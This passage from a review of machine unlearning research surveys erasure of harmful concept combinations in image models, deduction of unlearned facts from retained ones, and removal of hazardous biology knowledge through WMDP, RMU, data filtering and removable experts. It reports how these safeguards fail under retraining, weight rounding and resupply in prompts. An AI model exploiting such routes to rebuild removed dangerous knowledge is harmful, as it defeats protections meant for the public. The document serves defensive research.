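For a combination, drawing only one of the two concepts is a good outcome, so the conditional rate is a harsh measure of erasure. CoGFD is supposed to stop the concepts from appearing together, but they still appeared together in 70% of its pictures. After erasure, the model drew the individual concepts correctly on their own 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% before. Zhang and colleagues used every method with its default settings, and they attribute part of the weak performance to SDXL, because most of the methods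 were designed for older models.

The model may also have nothing distinct to erase for the harmful combination. Zhang and colleagues examined which parts of a picture FLUX.1 linked to which words. The model located each concept but showed no separate sign of the harmful meaning. In the feature space of CLIP, the image classifier mentioned earlier, the combined pictures lay close to pictures of their parts and did not form their own group. The CLIP result is suggestive at best, because CLIP is a different network from the one that draws the picture. But it fits the lesson from the memes, that the offence often depends on knowledge a model doesn't need to draw the scene.

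Removing several unwanted concepts from one picture is a different and easier problem, because each concept is itself a target. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a separate small add-on for each concept, such as Mario or a polar bear. They found that each add-on changed the model's predictions mainly in the part of the picture where its concept appeared, so they applied it only there. On pictures with two cartoon characters, this gave an erasure success rate of 55%, compared with 29% for an adapted version of MACE and 4% for a method designed for FLUX. The approach would not help with cards and chips, because both are allowed and the relation between them has no region of its own to edit.

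Erasing combinations could help prevent recomposition more generally. Nie and colleagues note that a model that has unlearned Superman might still produce someone very like him by combining a man, blue tights and a red cape. In one example, they erased the combination of a strong man and a black bat. The model stopped producing a recognisable Batman but could still mostly draw strong men and bats. They show sample pictures but no success rates. Even if the method works reliably, a developer must know which combinations to erase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

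### Ordinary pictures with the same ingredients

Many of the pairs in TwoHamsters are ambiguous. A council might want a picture of a city with garbage for a poster about litter, and a news site might want one of a city in a sandstorm for a weather report. A developer who blocked every picture containing both members of a pair would get a perfect defence rate, but would also block many innocent requests like these.

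The language model that wrote the benchmark's prompts was told to bring out the intended harm through how the two concepts interact, so the pictures should be less ambiguous than the list of pairs. But this also weakens the claim that the requests are ordinary and that the harm comes only from the combination. A filter that checks only the prompt text caught 83% of the unsafe cases, which suggests that the wording often revealed the harm.

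LLaVA-Guard's results are ambiguous in the same way. To check the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA-Guard the concepts in each picture, the harm it might do and to whom, and prompted it to classify the picture as safe or unsafe. They rechecked the pictures where its answer was unclear or differed from the intended label. Yet in the later test of filters, LLaVA-Guard recognised fewer than half of the unsafe pictures. Perhaps, like the untrained meme detectors, it lacked the cultural knowledge to identify the harm without that information. Or perhaps many of the pictures look harmful only to someone who already knows what to look for.

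People also disagree about such cases. The three experts who checked TwoHamsters had an agreement score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For Hateful Memes, Kiela and colleagues reported 0.68 on a similar scale, which they call moderate, even though their annotators had four hours of training and a written definition. Combinations can also change meaning, as coded words do on social platforms, so any list of forbidden pairs will go out of date.

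Benign confounders would help settle how much of this is real harm. TwoHamsters includes 500 prompts for safe combinations, but uses them to test whether a model can draw two concepts together. A closer equivalent of the skunk and the roses would keep the same pair of concepts and change the situation, for example by putting the cards and chips in a legal poker tournament. If a defence blocked this picture as often as one of illegal gambling, it would only have learned to recognise cards and chips.

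How much the ambiguity matters depends on the combination. No sexual image of a child is innocent, so a developer can try to block that combination completely and need only avoid damaging other pictures. Most requests for cards and chips are innocent, and an edit to the weights affects all of them. A check on the finished picture can at least take into account the rest of the scene and the user's request.

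## Can an unlearned fact be deduced from the facts a language model kept?

In a language model, the innocuous parts are facts, and the unwanted result is a conclusion that follows from them. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who obtains both facts can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child. Neither fact mentions both Camila and Wyatt, so an inspector who checked the kept facts one at a time would pass both.

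The example comes from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which first defined the problem formally.

### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). Let K be all the facts a model knows, and let R be a set of rules for deducing new facts from old ones. The rule in the example is

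(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules R can add nothing new. We can build it by starting with K, applying every rule, adding the results, and repeating until no new facts appear.

Now let k be the target fact and U the set of facts that an unlearning method removes. The method has deeply unlearned k if

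k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains of K without U. In words, nobody can deduce the target from the remaining facts by using the rules. If the method removes the target but leaves facts that imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

A method could meet this definition by deleting everything the model knows. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing the whole set blocks every deduction of the target, but removing only part of it does not. A target can have several such sets. If the model knew only the three facts about Camila's family, the developer could remove the child fact along with either the husband fact or the father fact.

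Two measures compare what a method removed with the minimal set M that it came closest to removing in full:

recall = |U ∩ M| / |M|

accuracy = the share of the facts outside M that the model still knows

A method that removed only the child fact would have a recall of ½ and an accuracy of 1. The definitions imply that the target remains deducible whenever recall is below 1, because a method that blocked every deduction would have removed every fact in some minimal set, and its recall would be 1.

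A supporting fact may itself follow from other facts. Removing the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier achieves nothing if the model retains the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila. The developer has to trace each fact back to the facts that imply it, so unlearning a single fact in Wu's test could require removing more than ten.

### The family test

For the test, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs. They wrote 48 rules for deducing family relationships and trained GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on the facts. They had considered using real knowledge bases but found too many gaps. For example, a database sometimes listed country B as a neighbour of country A but not A as a neighbour of B.

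The researchers chose 55 family facts and tried to remove them one at a time with four methods. Gradient ascent and the task vector method appeared in earlier sections. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a milder form of gradient ascent that compares the target's new probability with its probability under the original model. Like the task vector method, Who's Harry Potter uses a copy of the model overtrained on the target, but it adjusts next-word probabilities instead of the weights. Each method has a setting for how strongly it unlearns, so the researchers could trade accuracy for recall.

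No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, with an average recall of 0.75 when accuracy was at least 0.8, and an average accuracy of 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8. The 0.8 threshold was lenient, because a recall of 0.8 leaves the target deducible and an accuracy of 0.8 means losing about 140 of the 700 facts to forget one. When gradient ascent reached the recall threshold on the two Llama models, they retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, which were closer to the target.

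This test was a starting point in 2024. The models it used are now old, and its rules have no exceptions. In a real family, the rule used to deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child would be wrong if Camila were his stepmother.

### Evidence instead of proof

Facts about the real world, unlike those about an invented family, often make a conclusion likely without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a language model as a judge instead of fixed rules. From a large public knowledge base, they took 200 facts that each of two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had already learned, and tried to remove them with five methods. Then they asked each unlearned model about related facts, kept the ones it affirmed with enough confidence, and collected chains of up to three facts that linked the target fact's subject to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini rated from 0 to 5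 how strongly these facts implied the target.

The effectiveness score is the relative fall in this rating. If the rating was 5 before unlearning and 2 afterwards, the score is 0.6. For comparison, Wei and colleagues calculated a score from the model's confidence in the target fact alone. Taking the related facts into account lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half.

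Some of these percentages are large because the unlearning had barely worked. In one setting the score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. The settings where unlearning worked better are more informative. Among the Llama settings that left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, the best score was 0.690 for the target alone and 0.585 with related facts included. A different method scored 0.904 with related facts included, but it changed more than 80% of the answers about neighbouring facts.

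The inferences vary in quality. One model lost the fact that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but retained the fact that it borders Bernardsville, which is in that county. This makes the unlearned fact likely. Another model lost the fact that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers but retained the fact that he worked there. The two facts are almost the same, much as "kitten" can still produce a cat after a developer erases "cat". In a third case, o4-mini inferred that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place because the unlearned model associated the firm with a property company that owned the building. This is weak evidence, since property companies own buildings by many different architects.

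The result also depends on how confident the model must be before a fact counts. When Wei and colleagues raised that threshold, weaker supporting facts no longer counted and the same unlearning appeared more effective. The ratings from o4-mini agreed closely with those of three PhD students on 50 examples, but Wei and colleagues warn that a determined person could find inferences that both missed.

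### Cutting the supporting paths

Some of the same researchers then developed DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), a method for removing the supporting facts as well. They introduced it in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026). The paper's example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, in the Harry Potter books, are siblings. A model that has unlearned this may still retain the fact that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both.

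DUMIC first searches for supporting paths, which are chains of kept facts from which the target follows. It asks the model for facts about Ron, then for facts about the people and things named in the answers, and continues until a chain reaches Ginny or becomes too long. A tool that reads the model's intermediate layers suggests names that aren't in its answers. On Gemma4-31B, this tool increased the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376.

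Next, another language model checks whether the facts on each path support the target. Two people can be connected without being siblings, so many paths fail this check. DUMIC also discards facts to which the model being edited assigns low confidence.

The last step is to choose which facts to remove. Suppose the search has found two paths, with these confidences:

| Path | First fact | Second fact |
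|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | Arthur is Ron's father (0.9) | Arthur is Ginny's father (0.7) |
| Through Molly | Molly is Ron's mother (0.8) | Molly is Ginny's mother (0.6) |

Removing one fact from a path breaks it, so a cut needs at least one fact from each path. DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, and the minimum cut has the lowest total weight. The four cuts that remove exactly one fact from each path have weights of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 and 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The last is the minimum cut, which removes both facts about Ginny's parents and keeps both facts about Ron's. Removing all four facts would have a total weight of 3.0.

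When two paths are separate, a developer can remove the fact with the lower confidence on each. Real paths often share facts, which makes the choice harder. If a single fact with a confidence of 0.9 lay on both paths, removing it alone would break both, and its confidence is lower than the 1.3 total for the other cut. Once DUMIC has found the minimum cut, it adds those facts to the forget set with the target, and the developer runs an ordinary unlearning method on the whole set.

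### What the cut gains and costs

Wang and colleagues built a reference graph of 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model, they targeted the 100 learned facts with the most supporting paths in the graph.

Their effectiveness score is based on the least certain fact in each path. A path scores 1 if, after unlearning, the model gets any of its facts wrong or answers "unknown". Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the model's lowest confidence across the path's facts. In the example, if the model still answered both questions on the Arthur path correctly but its lowest confidence fell from 0.7 to 0.35, the path would score 0.5. The researchers average these scores over the paths for each target, then over all the targets. Local utility is the share of answers about other nearby facts that stay the same.

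These are the results for Gemma4-31B with NPO and a retain set:

| Facts removed | Size of forget set | Effectiveness | Local utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Removing every supporting fact broke almost all the paths, but it also changed about 80% of the model's answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage but lost most of the gain in effectiveness, probably in part because DUMIC can cut only the paths it finds. On Gemma, it found 1,376 usable paths, while the reference graph contained 2,794.

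We also need to read the effectiveness score together with utility, because a model that no longer works can still get a perfect score. When the researchers used plain gradient ascent on Gemma to remove all the supporting facts, effectiveness was 1.000, but local utility and the score on a separate reasoning test both fell to zero.

DUMIC's larger forget set could also explain its advantage. Wang and colleagues tested this on the second model, Qwen3.5-27B, by expanding the target-only forget set from 100 examples to 236, the same size as DUMIC's. For NPO with a retain set, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716, compared with 0.883 for DUMIC. Across the five unlearning methods they tried, the larger forget set alone accounted for between a third and three quarters of DUMIC's improvement. Choosing supporting facts produced the rest, but it also lowered local utility with every method.

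The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, average effectiveness was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. It fell from 0.996 to 0.485 for one variant of NPO, but only from 0.992 to 0.841 for gradient ascent. The number of targets may not be the only cause, because targets were added in descending order of how many supporting paths they had. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of those paths.

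### Can the model draw the conclusion itself?

These effectiveness scores don't measure whether the unlearned model itself deduces the target. Wu's recall counts the facts that a method removed, Wei's score depends on another model's reasoning, and Wang's measures confidence in the supporting facts. The scores therefore apply most directly when a person asks the model for the kept facts and deduces the target without the model's help.

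Other researchers have questioned the unlearned model itself, using multi-hop questions, which require two or more facts. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that should forget that Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive. Answering where Tesla's chief executive was born requires that fact as an intermediate step. After the researchers applied NPO with a retain set to Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on direct questions about the forgotten facts fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, but accuracy on multi-hop questions that depend on those facts fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%.

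This is evidence of failed unlearning, but not of deduction from kept facts. To answer "Pretoria", the model must either still have the supposedly forgotten fact about Tesla or have learned a direct association between Tesla's chief executive and Pretoria. Either would be knowledge that unlearning left behind, whereas in recomposition the model would deduce the forgotten fact from facts it kept. The accuracy on direct questions also shows that the model had kept about two thirds of the facts it was meant to lose.

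In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) found a similar gap on Llama-3-8B. Their effectiveness scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more complete forgetting. NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.406 on questions with two or three steps. It scored lowest, at 0.209, on questions that reversed the fact, such as asking whose father Xavier is instead of who Wyatt's father is.

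Their own method, NEDS, scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-hop questions and 0.725 on reversed ones. It trains the model to forget the target while preserving ten closely related facts. That is a reasonable way to avoid damage, but some of the preserved facts may imply the target, and NEDS would then protect facts that DUMIC would remove. Dahal and colleagues tested whether the model kept other knowledge by using facts chosen so that the target couldn't be deduced from them, so the result doesn't show whether a developer can preserve the supporting facts and still prevent the deduction.

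The form of the question matters too. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark with six kinds of reasoning. The score is the percentage by which accuracy fell from its original level, so 100 means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means it answers more of them correctly than before. The table shows three of the paper's six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Attention shifting reduces the influence of important words from the forget set on the model's answers.

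| Reasoning required | Task vector | Gradient ascent | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct question) | 59.0 | 72.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain two facts | 63.5 | 82.8 | −16.3 |
| Apply a general rule to one case | 52.7 | 76.7 | −54.8 |
| Recognise another name for the same thing | 39.8 | 69.1 | 61.5 |
| Combine two conditions | 69.4 | 74.7 | 72.5 |
| Eliminate the alternatives | 34.9 | 33.3 | 71.0 |
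| Reason backwards from a negated consequence | 27.6 | 88.6 | −43.9 |

In an example of the last kind, ripe strawberries are red and this fruit is not, so it is not a ripe strawberry. The task vector method scored 63.5 on chained facts but 27.6 on this kind of reasoning, and two larger models showed a similar gap. Gradient ascent did not have that weakness on Llama, but it did worst there on elimination. A test using only chained facts would therefore have made both methods look more effective than they were.

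The table does not show why the answers survived. A question that asks the model to eliminate alternatives may supply much of the answer itself. If it lists the candidates and rules out all but one, someone who never knew the fact can answer it. Qian and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the original, not with a model that never learned the fact, so they can't tell whether a correct answer comes from surviving knowledge or from help in the question. They also used language models to write and check the questions, and acknowledge that this may have introduced shortcuts.

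### When models fail to combine facts they know

Even if a model keeps all the supporting facts, it may not be able to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies, which named each person's closest friend. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but only about 1% when they had to give the birthday of someone's friend without writing out any steps.

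For some of the people, Karmim and colleagues then added training statements that combined two facts. This raised accuracy on two-step questions to as much as 76% for people in that group whom the later question-and-answer training had not covered. Accuracy stayed at 1–2% for people who had never appeared in a combined statement. The models had learned to combine facts about particular people and did not apply the skill to anyone else.

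Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause by training an eight-layer network on invented symbols. When the network knew that A leads to B and that B leads to C, it could deduce that A leads to C if the B-to-C fact had also been the second step in another two-step training example. It failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

By the fifth layer, the network had usually identified B. The upper layers then had to use B to find C, but training on single facts had taught them only to convert an answer found by the lower layers into output. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that information passed through the same layers twice, the network could also combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

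So an unlearned model may fail to state the target even when it knows the facts that imply it. This failure gives a developer only weak protection, because a large model's training text combines facts in many ways and nobody knows which combinations it covers. A model that writes out its reasoning can also state the two facts first and then draw the conclusion from its own text. Karmim and colleagues note that the failure does not extend to facts supplied in the prompt, which suggests that writing them down would help.

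Wu's invented families would suit a comparison between an unlearned model and one that never learned the target facts. Researchers could train one model on everything except those facts, train another on everything and then unlearn them, and ask both models for the facts, letting them reason before answering. None of the studies discussed here reports this test.

### Should a developer delete true and innocent facts?

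Deep unlearning sets a stricter standard than matching a model retrained without the target fact, because the retrained model would still have learned about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about how much connected knowledge a developer should remove, or whether to remove some of it at all.

The argument for the stricter standard is strongest for private information. Suppose Camila asks a company to stop its model from revealing who her child is. She won't be satisfied if people can still work it out by asking the model two simple questions. It makes little difference to her whether the model states the fact or provides the two facts that imply it, because people can learn it either way.

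However, the supporting facts also concern other people. Xavier may not mind if the model keeps the fact of his marriage, and someone researching the Ross family may need to know who Wyatt's father is. DUMIC's minimum cut ignores this and chooses which facts to remove by the model's confidence in them, which is a rough guide to their value. In the Weasley example, it removes the facts naming Ginny's parents and keeps those naming Ron's because the model's confidence was slightly higher for Ron. The model may have low confidence in a fact about an obscure person that users would struggle to find elsewhere.

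Wang's score gives a wrong answer the same credit as "unknown", because both break the path. For a user who asks who Ginny's father is, though, "unknown" is a much better answer than the wrong man's name.

Removing supporting facts also achieves little when they are easy to find elsewhere. To stop a model from deducing that Bridgewater is in Somerset County, a developer might have to make it forget the locations of neighbouring towns, but anyone with a map could supply them again. The same is true of hazardous knowledge that can be deduced from textbook science.

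One alternative is to leave the supporting facts alone and refuse certain questions. Choi and colleagues' method, MUNCH, splits a multi-hop question into simpler ones and withholds an answer if the unlearned model is too uncertain about any of them. This is suppression, because MUNCH drafts its answers with the original model, which still contains the unlearned facts and which the developer has to keep. MUNCH could block a question about the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. It would not stop someone from asking separately who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, because the developer meant to keep both facts.

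Deep unlearning is easier to justify when the target is sensitive, few facts support it, and those facts are hard to find outside the model. In the Gemma experiment, the minimum cut added 132 supporting facts to a forget set of 100 targets. A company might accept deleting that many extra facts to protect someone's private life, but doing so would be hard to defend when anyone can look up the target fact.

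## Can dangerous knowledge be removed when it rests on ordinary science?

A developer may need to remove only a few other facts about Camila's family to make a model forget who her child is. Preventing a model from helping with cyberattacks is harder, because attackers rely on the same knowledge of networks, operating systems and programming as defenders. Nobody wants to delete that knowledge, which makes up a large part of computer science.

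Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe this as the difference between knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a single fact is fairly localised in a model, whereas a capability depends on many pieces of knowledge working together, often from several fields. Harmful capabilities could therefore emerge from individually harmless pieces. For example, a model that had unlearned a security exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. This worry is plausible, but they report no experiment in which it happened.

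### Measuring hazardous knowledge at one remove

Most research on removing dangerous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues developed it with academics and technical consultants (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The public version has 3,668 questions (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026).

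Because publishing questions about the most dangerous information would itself be risky, the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the withheld ones.

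Asking about components reflects a hope that when an attack needs several of them, removing one may be enough to prevent it. Li and colleagues tried to choose components that are mainly useful for attacks, so that a developer could remove them with little loss to anyone else.

They also introduced an unlearning method, now known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It edits a few layers of a language model so that hazardous text produces different internal activity. Let h_old(x) and h_new(x) be the lists of numbers that the original and edited models compute at a chosen layer for a text x. Training minimises the average of

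L = ‖h_new(x_f) − v‖² + α · ‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

where x_f is a hazardous text, x_r is an ordinary one and α sets the balance between them. The first term pushes the activity for hazardous text towards a target v, and the second keeps the activity for ordinary text as it was. In the first version of the method, v was the original activity shifted in the direction that separates prompts about a novice from prompts about an expert. The later version uses a fixed random vector.

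With the first version, the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model of the time, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the damage was worse in some related subjects. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

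### What a low score shows

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score is less informative, because a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

How much we can trust a low score depends on what produced it. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the edited model adds when it detects a hazardous context, which would be suppression. Li and colleagues used linear classifiers to look for surviving knowledge inside the model and found almost none. But linear classifiers can miss information stored in other ways, as the example of the two coins showed. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not prevent someone from reteaching the material to an open-weight model.

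Even ordinary compression can undo unlearning. Developers often round a model's weights to a small set of values to save memory. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that after gradient-based unlearning, rounding raised scores on the biology questions by several percentage points. The unlearning had changed each weight so slightly that rounding often cancelled the change.

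Scores in the middle of the range are particularly hard to interpret. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore used two stricter tests. One used only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

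### Leaving the subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would resist retraining better if it had never learned the hazardous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. The strictest version deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a second model reviewed the flagged documents for the final phase and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

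When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

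These results are evidence that a model will not easily rebuild a filtered subject from the science that remains. The models could not answer the questions even though more than 90% of the documents were kept. But the models were weak even for 2025, and they answered without reasoning step by step. Many of the questions were also about particular experimental findings, which nobody could work out from general biology, so the test is less informative about conclusions that do follow from textbook science.

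This may also explain the contrast with images, where Friedrich and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data still produced unsafe pictures. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

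Later work suggests that removing dangerous data may not be enough. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that relatively little further training could reverse the effects of filtering in models trained on protein sequences rather than text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing all information from the harmful data does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering, because safe data can still support a harmful task.

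The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think collecting good training material would be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

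### When the missing information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. This is resupply, because the prompt contained the answer, but it shows that the models could still understand and use the material after filtering.

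Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right document could simply read it, so the model adds little. This reply is good when one abstract contains the answer, but weaker when the answer depends on many documents that the reader would struggle to find, understand and combine.

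### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

After filtering, a model can still learn about the unwanted subject from the remaining data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to counteract this during training. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

They began with a large collection of educational web pages, removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the models worse at predicting medical text.

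To measure resistance, they trained each finished model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. These are the results for the largest models, with about a billion parameters. The last two columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one before this retraining, measured by its loss on the correct answers to test questions:

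| Method | Tokens needed to catch up (millions) | Increase in loss, medicine | Increase in loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression during training made relearning take more than 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone did. It also harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering or RMU did. The relearning advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters to 14 at 521 million and 20 at a billion.

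However, these are multiples of a small number, since 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. We can't compare this directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model had learned particular facts.

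Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions during retraining. Throughout, the suppressed models stayed behind those trained with document filtering. Suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of the longest runs, so it may delay the relearning of medical facts more than prevent it.

Medicine is also an imperfect substitute for a dangerous subject because it is very broad and appears throughout ordinary writing. We can't tell from these experiments whether a narrow hazardous field would be easier to suppress because it overlaps less with other text, or harder because a few papers could be enough to teach it.

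### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts

A developer can try to confine unwanted material to detachable parameters instead of deleting it, as Rajan and colleagues did with images. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this as a way to cope with imperfect labels, because some harmful text that a filter missed may still mainly affect the detachable parameters.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, developed a version called REX for language models that have already been trained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which parts of each layer are divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX has four steps:

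1. Find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and add copies of them.
2. Train the model further, allowing hazardous text to change only the new experts and general text to change only the original ones. The router learns from both.
3. Detach the new experts.
4. Use a light application of RMU to clean up what remains.

Detaching the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, lowered its WMDP biology score by 48.4 percentage points and changed its MMLU score by less than three. Jin and colleagues then gave the model 250 million tokens of ordinary further training. Its biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score with the best competing unlearning method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

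In this comparison, Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts before the further training, so that these experts could absorb hazardous knowledge, and detached them again before testing. The competing methods had no removable part. The result is useful to a developer who wants to finish training a model and then release a safer version, but it does not show how that version would respond if someone else retrained it without those experts. The final 42.8% is also hard to interpret, because a model could score higher by always choosing the longest answer.

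### Learning from scattered hints

Even a very good filter may leave indirect evidence about the subject it removes. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used a harmless geography puzzle to test whether a model could piece such evidence together.

The researchers gave five well-known cities, including Paris, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between each of these and other cities. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, which is somewhere on a large circle that passes close to both Paris and London. An exact distance from a second city would normally narrow this to two points, and a third would usually show which was right. The researchers made the task harder by adding errors to the distances and leaving out all comparison cities within 2,000 km.

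Each mystery city appeared in 5,045 training examples, none of which gave its real name. The researchers asked the model to name the city with none of those examples in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Another task resembled the coin example from the first section. The model had to learn the values of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, from statements about whether sums of them were odd or even. Suppose we know whether each of these three sums is odd:

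- X1 + X2 + X3
- X1 + X2 + X4
- X1 + X3 + X4

Adding all three gives 3·X1 + 2·X2 + 2·X3 + 2·X4, which is odd exactly when X1 is 1. With only one or two of the statements, X1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After training on many such statements, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models can therefore sometimes learn a hidden value even when no single training example reveals it.

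The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could state the rule for most of the simple arithmetic functions it learned from examples, but it struggled with more complicated functions and with examples from an unlabelled mixture of two functions. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two models. The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to be dangerous. Current models are far more capable, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

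The training data was also unusually helpful. It contained thousands of statements about each city, all using the same label, whereas hints about a filtered subject would be scattered across unrelated documents that use different terms. Treutlein and colleagues note, however, that the variety of real training data might make the inference easier.

An even more important difference is that nobody had removed knowledge of Paris from GPT-3.5. The model had already learned facts such as where Paris is and what people eat there, and only had to connect them with a new name. A model trained on filtered data would have to form the missing idea itself.

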